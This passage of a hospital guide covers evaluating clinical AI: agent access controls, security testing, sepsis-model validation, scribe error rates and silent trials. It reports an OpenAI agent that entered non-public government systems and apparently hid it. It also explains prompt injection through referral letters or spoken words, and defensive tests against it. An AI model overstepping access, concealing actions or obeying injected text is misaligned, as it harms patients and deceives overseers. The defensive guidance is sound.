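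The agent also gets every permission the receptionist has, such as changing addresses or viewing other clinics' lists, although it needs only the appointment book. The council advises hospitals to treat agents as a new kind of insider, and describes an agent with excessive access to the health record as "functionally equivalent to a compromised insider".

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Health care's emerging risk* that experts worry an outsider could hijack an agent working under a doctor's supervision and use it to look up sensitive records and move between systems. An agent may also exceed its task without being hijacked. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that, while researching public health spending in Australia in the summer of 2026, entered non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide what it had done.

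Giving the agent its own identity would change what the hospital can see and control:

| | Receptionist's login | Separate identity for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Shows the receptionist for both | Shows whether the person or the agent acted |
| Reach | Everything the receptionist can open | Only the clinic's appointment book |
| Duration | As long as the session stays open | A set period for each task |
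| Unusual activity | Hard to tell from the receptionist's normal work | Easier to spot against the agent's usual pattern |
| Stopping it | Locks the receptionist out too | Leaves the receptionist working |

Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and executive at Imprivata, suggested the time limit. Imprivata sells access-control products and would profit from the advice, but the council's guide independently recommends separate identities, minimum permissions and monitoring for unusual behavior.

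The hospital should still name a person responsible for each agent and end the agent's access when that person leaves or the task ends. Old permissions can cause harm without any hacking, as when a meeting recorder joined an Ontario hospital's meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. Separate identities do not prevent every error, because an agent allowed to change only appointments can still change the wrong one. For medication and other orders, the council advises having AI recommend a change and a person carry it out.

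### Testing for weaknesses specific to AI

Ordinary security tests check for faults in code, weak passwords and missing patches. A scribe needs those tests, but its model can behave badly even when its code is sound. The council therefore asks hospitals to work through a list of ten risks for language models from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. Some are familiar problems in a new form, such as a flood of requests that overloads the system. Two are especially important for patient data.

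The first is hidden instructions, usually called prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. A referral letter from outside the hospital could contain wording that the model follows as though the doctor had typed it. With a scribe, someone could say the wording aloud during the visit. NHS England warns that attackers can use this weakness to extract personal data. Hosting the model on site does not remove the weakness, because the model may still process text from outside. The Brussels assistant, for example, reads letters from other care providers that arrive through a regional network.

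A model can also leak information through its outputs. It may reveal information about another patient, repeat material from its training, or disclose its setup instructions, which sometimes contain passwords. Encryption does not prevent these leaks, because the tool delivers the information to the user in readable form.

Vendors' own assessments may not cover the risks of hidden instructions or of private data appearing in a draft. Heidi's assessment lists nine risks, including data breaches, staff error, system failure and misheard drug names, but omits both of these. A hospital that accepted it as its security review would not have examined either one.

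The council recommends testing in a separate copy of the system before launch. For the scribe, hospital staff or an outside specialist could use invented patients and check that:

- text or speech in a consultation cannot change the scribe's instructions
- a draft contains nothing from another patient's visit
- the scribe cannot open or change records outside its task
- unusual behavior triggers an alert that someone receives
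- the hospital's systems do not act on a draft before a clinician has approved it

The tester should record the version and settings. If a weakness remains, a named person has to decide whether to accept it, and the committee should see that decision before approving the pilot.

Saint-Luc can control when its model changes, but customers of cloud vendors often cannot. Before an update, its staff test the new model on medical exam questions and the hospital's own standard tasks. Selected doctors then use it for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it on their advice. These tests mostly measure whether the model is useful. A hospital copying the method should also repeat its security tests, because a model that answers the exam questions correctly could still obey an instruction hidden in a letter.

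### Planning for failure and for leaving

NHS England and the council both give 99.9% availability as an example of what a contract might require. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and the council's version does not count scheduled maintenance as downtime. During an outage, a heart clinic can return to typing notes, provided its doctors know when the scribe has stopped and whether it saved the visit in progress.

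A security incident may not require switching the tool off. The council describes four stages of response: slowing the tool down, restricting its inputs and outputs, removing some of its functions, and shutting it down. Staff need a plan for continuing care at each stage, and should rehearse it with the vendor before launch. They also have to save the model's inputs, outputs and logs before anyone resets the system, or they may never learn which patients the incident affected.

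The vendor's supplier can also end a product. The council advises asking for 12 to 18 months' notice before a product is discontinued, but a scribe vendor cannot guarantee that for a model it rents from a company such as OpenAI. If that company withdraws the model, the vendor has to replace it, perhaps at short notice. The scribe may keep its name and appearance, but the hospital should treat it as a new version and test it again.

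When a hospital ends its contract with a vendor, it should export the data it needs before the vendor starts deleting. Tandem, for instance, promises to erase everything, including backups, within 30 days of the contract's end. That protects patients' privacy, but it would also destroy any transcript the hospital still needed to investigate a complaint. The hospital's IT staff then have to cancel the tool's passwords and connections, since an attacker could use an old connection to get into the health record.

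### Secure tools that make clinical errors

A tool can pass all of these checks and still give doctors wrong information. The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells organizations in its May 2026 AI cybersecurity framework to maintain a broader program for risks beyond security.

The Brussels assistant had strong privacy protection, with a completed impact assessment, a model on the hospital's own server and access limited to what each doctor could already see. In a one-month study by Griot and colleagues, 28 senior doctors held 482 conversations with it. The doctors reported that it left out pathology results, which the record system had not indexed correctly. It also misread part of a score for bleeding risk and seemed to confuse preventive with therapeutic doses of blood thinners. None of these errors exposed any data, so security reviewers would have had no reason to look for them.

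The pilot cannot show how common such errors were, because the doctors rated only 47 of the 815 answers they could have rated, 25 positively and 22 negatively. Even the positive ratings are an unreliable measure of accuracy. One doctor approved an answer while commenting that it had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on.

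## Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

In local validation, analysts run the tool on their hospital's own records and compare its output with what happened. For a sepsis model, they decide which patients had sepsis and count how often the model flagged those patients in time. For an AI scribe, they compare draft notes with what people said during the visits.

### Five measures of accuracy

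Suppose a model scores 100 patients, 10 of whom develop sepsis. It alerts for 24 patients, 6 with sepsis and 18 without.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert | 72 of 90, or 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are right | 6 of 24, or 25% |
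| Area under the curve | Chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without | Two patients with sepsis score 30 and 12; five without score 20, 15, 8, 5 and 2. The patient with sepsis scores higher in 8 of the 10 possible pairs, or 0.80 |
| Calibration | Match between predicted risk and what happens | Of 50 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 5 should develop sepsis. If 10 do, the model understates the risk |

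The area under the curve is measured on a graph of sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off, so it stays the same when a hospital moves the cut-off. It also doesn't measure calibration, because doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the patients ranked in the same order.

Each of these measures can differ between hospitals. Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If 2% of patients developed sepsis instead of 10%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model in the example would give 12 correct alerts and 196 false ones per 1,000 patients. Only about 6% of its alerts would be right.

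Sensitivity and specificity depend on a hospital's patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals. With the same cut-off for all patients, the model had 35% sensitivity and 99% specificity in patients under 34, compared with 67% and 68% in those over 69. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would therefore catch more of its cases than one with young patients, but would also get far more false alarms.

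The area under the curve was 0.86 for all patients but 0.75 for those over 69. Ranking patients is harder when most of them are already at fairly high risk. Calibration can fail when the local rate of sepsis differs from the rate where the developer built the model. Calibration matters most near the cut-off, where a small error in the predicted risk can change whether staff act. Epic's second model gives a score from 0 to 100 that is not a probability, so a score of 25 doesn't mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

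### The 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when *JAMA Internal Medicine* published what University of Michigan researchers described as the first independent test of the model. The researchers reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these, or 7%.

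Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At Michigan's cut-off score of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model alerted for 18% of all hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so most of its correct alerts would have added little to what doctors were already doing.

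Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict which cases doctors will recognize and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition less useful to hospitals and patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

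Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model before testing it and had used a low cut-off. It said a low cut-off suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. The lack of tuning might partly explain the low area under the curve, but the cut-off can't, because the area doesn't depend on it.

### What later tests found

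A second Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the first version of the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. This makes the model look accurate on old records but gives the doctor no new information.

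In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments. The sensitivity they measured depended heavily on which alerts they counted. The model alerted at some point in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits in which patients had sepsis, or 41%. When the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window, sensitivity was 14.7%.

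Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, and the second version, from 2022, did better at every site and every cut-off. It also held up better when they counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. On those scores, its area under the curve was 0.80 to 0.90, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician's first order, depending on the site.

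| Test | Version | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60%, set by the researchers | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | Second, tuned to each site | 0.82–0.92 | 60%, set by the researchers | 13–26% |
| Three Boston-area hospitals, 2024 | Second, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

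These figures give each patient one result. In practice, the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with each alert. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every correct one. They argue that the usual method overstates a model's accuracy because, for patients with sepsis, it counts only the highest score in the hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to have shorter stays, which leaves less time for a false alarm.

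Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores and got 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period, so the drop to 0.62 may not be typical. But their hospitals had tuned the model, and Wong's team did not average the results hour by hour as Tuttle's team did. A hospital should ask for both per-patient and per-score results. The per-patient result helps with decisions such as whether to add someone to a watchlist, while the per-score result is closer to what a nurse experiences.

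Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. An early false alarm can silence the alert that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting switched on.

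### Choosing the cut-off

The 2021 Michigan results show how a cut-off affects staff. Among 10,000 admissions with a 7% rate of sepsis, 700 patients have it. With 33% sensitivity, the model finds 231 of them and misses 469. It also raises false alarms for 17% of the 9,300 patients without sepsis, which is 1,581 patients. Staff therefore get 1,812 alerts, of which about one in eight is correct. This counts one alert per admission, and repeat alerts would add to the total.

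The table shows what happens when the hospital moves the cut-off. The first and last rows are illustrative, calculated for a model that ranks patients about as well as this one did.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 58% | 60% | 406 | 294 | 3,720 | 10% |
| Michigan's | 33% | 83% | 231 | 469 | 1,581 | 13% |
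| Higher | 12% | 95% | 84 | 616 | 465 | 15% |

A higher cut-off reduces false alarms, as Epic said, but with this model it would also have left nearly nine in ten cases without an alert. Epic's own figures were more favorable. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* cites an Epic report in which 16% of alerts were right at a cut-off of 4% and 50% at a cut-off of 40%. A committee shown figures like these should also ask for the sensitivity at each cut-off, because a tool can miss many cases even when a high share of its alerts are right.

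Only a better model can find more cases without adding false alarms. In the 2026 study, the second version had 60% sensitivity at Michigan, with the same 83% specificity as the first version in 2021. Among the 10,000 admissions, it would find 420 cases instead of 231 with the same 1,581 false alarms. That would make 21% of its alerts correct. Michigan measured 13%, hardly more than in 2021, because only 4.1% of the patients in the new study had sepsis. The two studies also defined sepsis differently, and the later one excluded some early cases. A committee that compared only the share of correct alerts would have missed most of the improvement.

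The right cut-off depends on what staff do after an alert. If a nurse makes a two-minute check, seven false alarms for each real case may be acceptable. If the alert leads straight to antibiotics, the same rate would expose many patients to drugs they don't need. Before it looks at the results, the hospital should decide how many alerts its staff can handle. Otherwise it may choose the cut-off that makes the model look best.

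### How many cases a test needs

The number of patients with the condition limits how precisely a hospital can measure sensitivity. Suppose the model catches 60 of 100 sepsis cases. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) = 0.096

With 100 sepsis cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. With 400 cases, the range narrows to about 55% to 65%, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. In the Boston-area hospitals, 3.3% of hospitalizations involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital needs about 3,000 admissions to get 100 cases and 12,000 to get 400. A large hospital can collect these in months, but a small one may need years, and by then the vendor may have changed the model.

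Serious errors in AI-written notes are rare enough that a test may find none. If 1% of notes contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 300 notes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean result in 300 notes therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of notes checked gives a quick estimate of the highest error rate that a clean result can't rule out.

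The heart clinic in the earlier example checks 25 notes a week, so it needs 12 weeks to reach 300. With 900 visits a month, an error rate of 1% would still put a serious error in nine notes a month. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the clinic would have to check 3,000 notes, which would take more than two years. The checks can rule out these rates only if staff pick the notes at random and notice every serious error.

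### Testing tools that write text

Two good clinicians can write different notes about the same visit, so testers can't simply mark a note right or wrong, as they can an alert. They have to compare the note with the conversation and judge each difference, looking for hallucinations and for missing information that belonged in the note.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They work at Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. They had GPT-4, now several generations old, write notes from the transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations. They repeated this in 18 different setups, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

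| Error | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 84, or 44% of hallucinations |
| Omission | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) | 286, or 17% of omissions |

The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the conversations, which were almost four times as long. Conversations also include greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note, so the share of relevant information missing from the notes must be higher than 3.45%.

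For a note of 30 sentences, the rates work out as follows:

- **Hallucinations:** 30 × 1.47% gives 0.44 false sentences per note. Major ones come to 0.19 per note. If errors occur independently, about 18% of notes contain at least one.
- **Omissions:** a 30-sentence note corresponds to a conversation of about 114 sentences, and 114 × 3.45% gives 3.9 omissions. Major ones come to 0.66 per note, and about 48% of notes contain at least one.

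Multiplying the omission rate by 30 instead of 114 would give only one omission per note. Treating errors as independent is a strong assumption. If errors cluster in difficult visits, fewer notes have a major error, but some have several. Both calculations apply to drafts that a doctor has not yet corrected.

The averages also mix good and bad setups. In one, the researchers had the model list facts before writing the note, to try to improve accuracy. Its 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 in an earlier setup without that step. The best setup for omissions had no major omissions and two major hallucinations. That result is encouraging, but with only 25 notes, the true rate of major omissions could still be about one note in nine. The team had also improved its instructions by repeatedly testing them on the same 25 conversations, so the scribe may do worse on new ones.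 TORTUS's *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a summary for customers, refers to "450 simulated NHS consultations", but the study used 450 notes from 25 consultations.

Other published tests are of little help in choosing a product. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist from March 2026, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, of which only two had tested the model on data from elsewhere and only one had analyzed risks to patient safety. Hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, so a vendor's figure means little unless the hospital knows what the testers counted and what they divided it by.

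A hospital can adapt the method for its own scribe test:

1. Pick visits at random, then add some that are likely to cause trouble, such as those with long drug lists or background noise.
2. Have a clinician list the important facts from the recording before reading the draft.
3. Have two reviewers mark false and missing items and rate how much harm each could do.
4. Report errors per note as well as per sentence.
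5. Check the signed note too, to find out which errors the doctor corrected.

### Scribes and chat tools in real care

UC Davis Health tested an AI scribe in real visits in the summer of 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that 31 doctors created 7,545 notes with it and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed something said during the visit, such as recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that posed a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

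With only 19 such notes, the true rate of serious errors could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. It could also be higher, because the doctors rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, without comparing them with transcripts. They may have forgotten the same detail that the scribe left out. But rating a note took a median of 38 seconds, so a hospital could have doctors rate most notes this way and check a smaller sample against the recordings.

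The doctors' corrections are the main safeguard, and there is little evidence of how well they work. At UC Davis, 960 notes had editing data, and doctors left 14.9% of them unchanged. If serious errors were as common in those drafts as in the rated ones, about eight of every 1,000 notes would enter the record unedited and with a serious error. Doctors probably edit bad drafts more than good ones, which would lower that number, but they can also edit a note and miss the error. *From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 article on training doctors to use scribes, points out that published studies mostly measure time and workload. They don't show whether doctors catch the mistakes.

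Some mistakes are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the scribe at a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic turned *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". Other mistakes look like ordinary medical text, such as "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which the same clinic found in a cardiologist's draft after the patient had talked about past cancer treatment. In a test on simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports errors in 46 of 2,160 items, or 2%. That total is a poor measure of the risk of harm, because it counts nine wrong dates of birth alongside an error that listed a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

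Humans make mistakes too, so a fair test compares the tool's work with theirs. In an April 2026 Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from the same recordings of five standardized primary care visits. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes* reports that 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI notes scored lower, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). This is strong evidence that a scribe's draft needs work, but weaker evidence about the finished notes, because no doctor had corrected the AI drafts. The human note-takers also worked from recordings rather than while seeing patients.

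Evidence on general-purpose chat tools in real care is thinner. The closest recent study, *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, tested a language model that summarized calls between doctors arranging transfers for heart attack patients. The model sometimes recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready, and two of the 31 summaries put events in the wrong order. Either mistake could mislead the receiving team about whether to give a drug.

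A hospital testing a chat tool has to test the prompt too, because changing the prompt alone can multiply the errors, as it did in the Tortus experiments. VA OIG found that VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts its staff shared or the text those prompts produced. Neither of VA's chat tools could search the web at the time of the inspection, but VA later turned on web search in one of them. A hospital could learn little from a test done before such a change about answers that draw on web pages.

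### Testing for bias

A tool can do well on average but badly for one group of patients. The usual check is to calculate the same measures separately by age, sex, race and other characteristics. UC Davis's committee asks for these breakdowns of both accuracy and calibration, and asks whether the hospital can reasonably reduce any unfairness it finds (Williams and colleagues).

In the Boston-area test, a bias check based only on the area under the curve would have missed a problem with young patients. The model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, even though its area under the curve for them was 0.87, slightly better than for patients overall. It ranked young patients well but scored most of them below the cut-off. A lower cut-off for this group might help, since very few of them triggered false alarms, though the hospital would have to test it first.

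Small numbers make most other comparisons uncertain. Tuttle and colleagues concluded that the model performed similarly across racial groups:

| Group | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 775 | 63% | 60–67% |
| Asian patients | 93 | 59% | 49–69% |
| Black patients | 77 | 60% | 49–71% |

These figures show no clear difference, but they can't rule out that the model catches 10 percentage points fewer cases among Black patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 50%, the hospitals would need about 390 cases in each group. At the rate in this study, collecting that many cases among Black patients would take about a year. Even very large hospitals have too few cases in some groups. MetroHealth contributed 103,818 encounters to the four-site study, but only 30 were sepsis cases in Asian patients.

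Wong and colleagues found no sign that the second version worked disproportionately worse by age, sex, race or ethnicity at the four sites, after accounting for how common sepsis was in each group. But their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis was overlooked and never treated don't count as cases. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, a model that also overlooks those patients will look fair. Having clinicians review a sample of records from patients who deteriorated without a sepsis diagnosis would help find these cases.

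A hospital with few patients in a group can combine several years of data, work with other hospitals, or have a clinician review every missed case in that group. To test a scribe, it can check extra notes from patients with strong accents or speech difficulties, which is much quicker than waiting for those patients to turn up in a random sample. The UC Davis doctors reported biased content in only four of 356 notes, but they judged one note at a time. Reviewing notes this way can reveal unfair wording but not whether the scribe makes more mistakes with some patients than with others.

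The report to the committee should give the range for each group, or "not known" where the numbers are too small. If there is a real gap, Ngwu recommends deciding whether to change the cut-off, add safeguards, limit who the tool is used for, or not use it.

### Whether every hospital has to test for itself

Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals should validate the sepsis model locally. Their finding that cut-offs and missing scores differed between sites supports this. VA OIG notes that federal safety guides for electronic health records also call for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data" when hospitals use generative AI.

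The reasons for hospitals to share testing are mostly practical. A hospital with 1,500 admissions a year and the Boston-area rate of sepsis would need two years to collect 100 cases, and even then could only place a tool's sensitivity within a range of about 20 points. It may also have no statistician. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate models, but also warned that more complex models could create "insurmountable barriers to local external validation". Developers would then have to publish more about how a model performs and where they tested it, or share their code and data so that others could check it (Fierce Healthcare).

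Ngwu's framework allows both approaches, since it calls for tests in a "local or otherwise suitably representative population". Deciding what counts as representative is hard, because two hospitals with similar patients can still differ in how quickly they process the blood tests that the sepsis model needs.

The stronger position is to divide the work. Hospitals can share the parts that need many patients or specialist skills, such as defining cases, writing the analysis code, measuring overall accuracy and testing small groups. The four-site study worked much like this. Each site analyzed its own data with a common method, and the researchers pooled the results without sharing patient records. Each hospital would still have to check what depends on its own systems:

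- whether the right data reaches the tool, and in time
- how many alerts each possible cut-off would produce
- whether results on a modest local sample are roughly in line with the shared ones
- for a scribe, how it copes with the hospital's specialties, languages and note templates

A small hospital can do most of this. Counting alerts doesn't require anyone to decide who had sepsis, and a few hundred admissions are enough to show that a cut-off would produce more alerts than the nurses can handle. A modest sample can also reveal a large failure, though it can't prove that the tool is accurate. If shared tests found a sensitivity of 60% and the model catches only 5 of the hospital's first 30 sepsis cases, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the hospital should look for a fault before going further.

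## Silent trials, pilots, approval and monitoring

A test on old records uses data that is already complete. In live use, a tool has only the data that has reached the system so far, and staff have to notice its output and find time to act on it. A silent trial tests the tool on live data, and a pilot tests what staff do with the output.

| What old records miss | What a silent trial shows | What a pilot shows |
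|---|---|---|
| Late or missing data | How many scores lack an input, and how long each score takes | Whether alerts reach a nurse in time to act |
| Staff response | Nothing, because staff don't see the output | How often staff act on alerts, including wrong ones |
| Workload | How many alerts each ward would get | How long each alert takes, and what work staff put off |

### What old records hide

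Some data in old records was added after staff would have needed the prediction. *Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* describes a model for finding emergency patients likely to fall in the next six months. Its inputs included diagnosis codes for the visit, but professional coders added some of these several days later, so the team had to remove the codes before it could use the model during visits.

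Even without such an obvious fault, accuracy tends to drop. Stanford researchers silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results, and *DEPLOYR* reports that the area under the curve was generally several percentage points lower than on old records. Likely reasons include changes in the data over time and data items that seemed available in the hospital's data warehouse but were not available live. The researchers recommend using the silent trial's figures to make the final decision on whether to launch.

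The patients may also have changed since the model was tested on old records. One hospital silently ran a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate. Patients who deteriorated accounted for 10.1% of the 375 chest X-rays in the silent run, compared with 20.3% in the test on old records (*An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*). For a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, that difference alone would cut the share of correct alerts from about 50% to 31%.

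### A silent trial that stopped a launch

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, researchers built a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On old images, its area under the curve was 0.90. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes running the model on new patients from August to December 2020, while the clinical team gave its usual care without seeing the predictions. The area under the curve fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model classed all 523 kidneys as needing surgery.

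The researchers first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the old records and more often had a blocked right kidney. Adding age and side to the model raised the area under the curve only to 0.51. The main cause of the poor performance was the image format. The old images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files, which gave the model different input even after the same cropping and adjustment. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the area to 0.85.

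Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. It scored 0.91 and caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but it also flagged 46% of those that did not. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a tool that prompts a closer look, but not for one that sends infants straight to invasive tests. If the hospital had launched the first model because it scored 0.90, it would have recommended surgery for every patient in the clinic.

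### Running a silent trial

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month wants to try a sepsis alert, and 33 of those patients develop sepsis. It could run the trial like this:

1. **Fix the version and cut-off.** Changing either one restarts the trial.
2. **Write down the measures and limits.** These could be the share of sepsis cases caught, alerts per ward per day, scores with missing inputs, and the time from a new blood result to a new score.
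3. **Connect the live feed** that the tool would use in care, not a nightly copy.
4. **Hide the output.** The scores go to a file that ward staff can't open. IT staff check that no score appears on a handover list or dashboard.
5. **Decide who had sepsis** without looking at the scores.
6. **Compare the results** with the test on old records and explain any large gap.
7. **Stop early** if the trial crosses a limit set in advance, such as missing inputs in more than 10% of scores for a week. The team fixes the fault and starts again.

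In three months, this hospital would see about 100 sepsis cases, enough to detect a large drop in sensitivity but not a small one. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a length-of-stay prediction model silently for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

The trial should record the time of every alert, because a model can rank patients well and still alert late. In the two county emergency departments where Epic's first sepsis model caught few cases, Ostermayer and colleagues found a median lead time of 0 minutes, so about half the alerts gave no advance warning.

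An AI scribe can also run silently if doctors keep typing their own notes and reviewers compare its hidden drafts with the recordings. Patients still have to know they are being recorded. A general-purpose chat tool can't run silently because it produces nothing until someone types a prompt.

Published silent trials are scarce. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of sepsis models in use, found three groups that had run one, for six months, three months and an unknown period. Most groups had not measured accuracy the same way before and after launch, so they could not tell whether a change in care came from the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* searched the literature up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies of any kind that evaluated clinical AI after development. It also cites a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who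 found no formal guidance on how to run one. Hospitals may run silent trials without publishing them, so these reviews can't show how common the practice is.

### Whether clinicians catch the tool's errors

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to check an AI tool's output, and a silent trial can't test that safeguard. Experiments suggest that clinicians catch some errors but accept many others.

In the most encouraging study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians read descriptions of difficult sepsis cases and chose fluids and blood pressure drugs. On 6,928 old records, the AI had done better than the original doctors overall, but not in several kinds of complex case. In the experiment, the AI recommended what an expert panel judged to be the best treatment in 31.8%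 of decisions. Physicians who saw its recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, often by improving a poor suggestion.

That result shows that doctors improved on bad advice, but not that the AI helped them. Physicians without AI chose the best treatment in 47.1% of decisions, and the difference could be due to chance. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid did worse than those who saw a single recommendation, and sometimes avoided a good treatment because it was on the list. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected this less directive advice to leave more room for judgment.

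Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a chatbot that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the chatbot was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the chatbot, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and showing sources is a common way to let doctors check a recommendation.

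Together, the physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of those 48 cases, or 35%. At that rate, giving wrong advice 50 times to doctors who would otherwise have been right would cause about 18 errors.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a hospital should accept, so the size of the drop may differ in real care. Showing the AI's reasoning may not help. It did not reduce the effect of misleading answers in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare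 Hematologic Diseases*, though that estimate is very imprecise.

A committee should treat a clinician's check as a safeguard with an unknown failure rate and use the pilot to measure that rate. For a sample of cases, clinicians can record their own judgment before they see the tool's output. The hospital can then count how often they switched to the tool's answer when it was wrong. Before the pilot, the hospital can also put known errors into practice cases that involve no real patients.

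### Running a pilot

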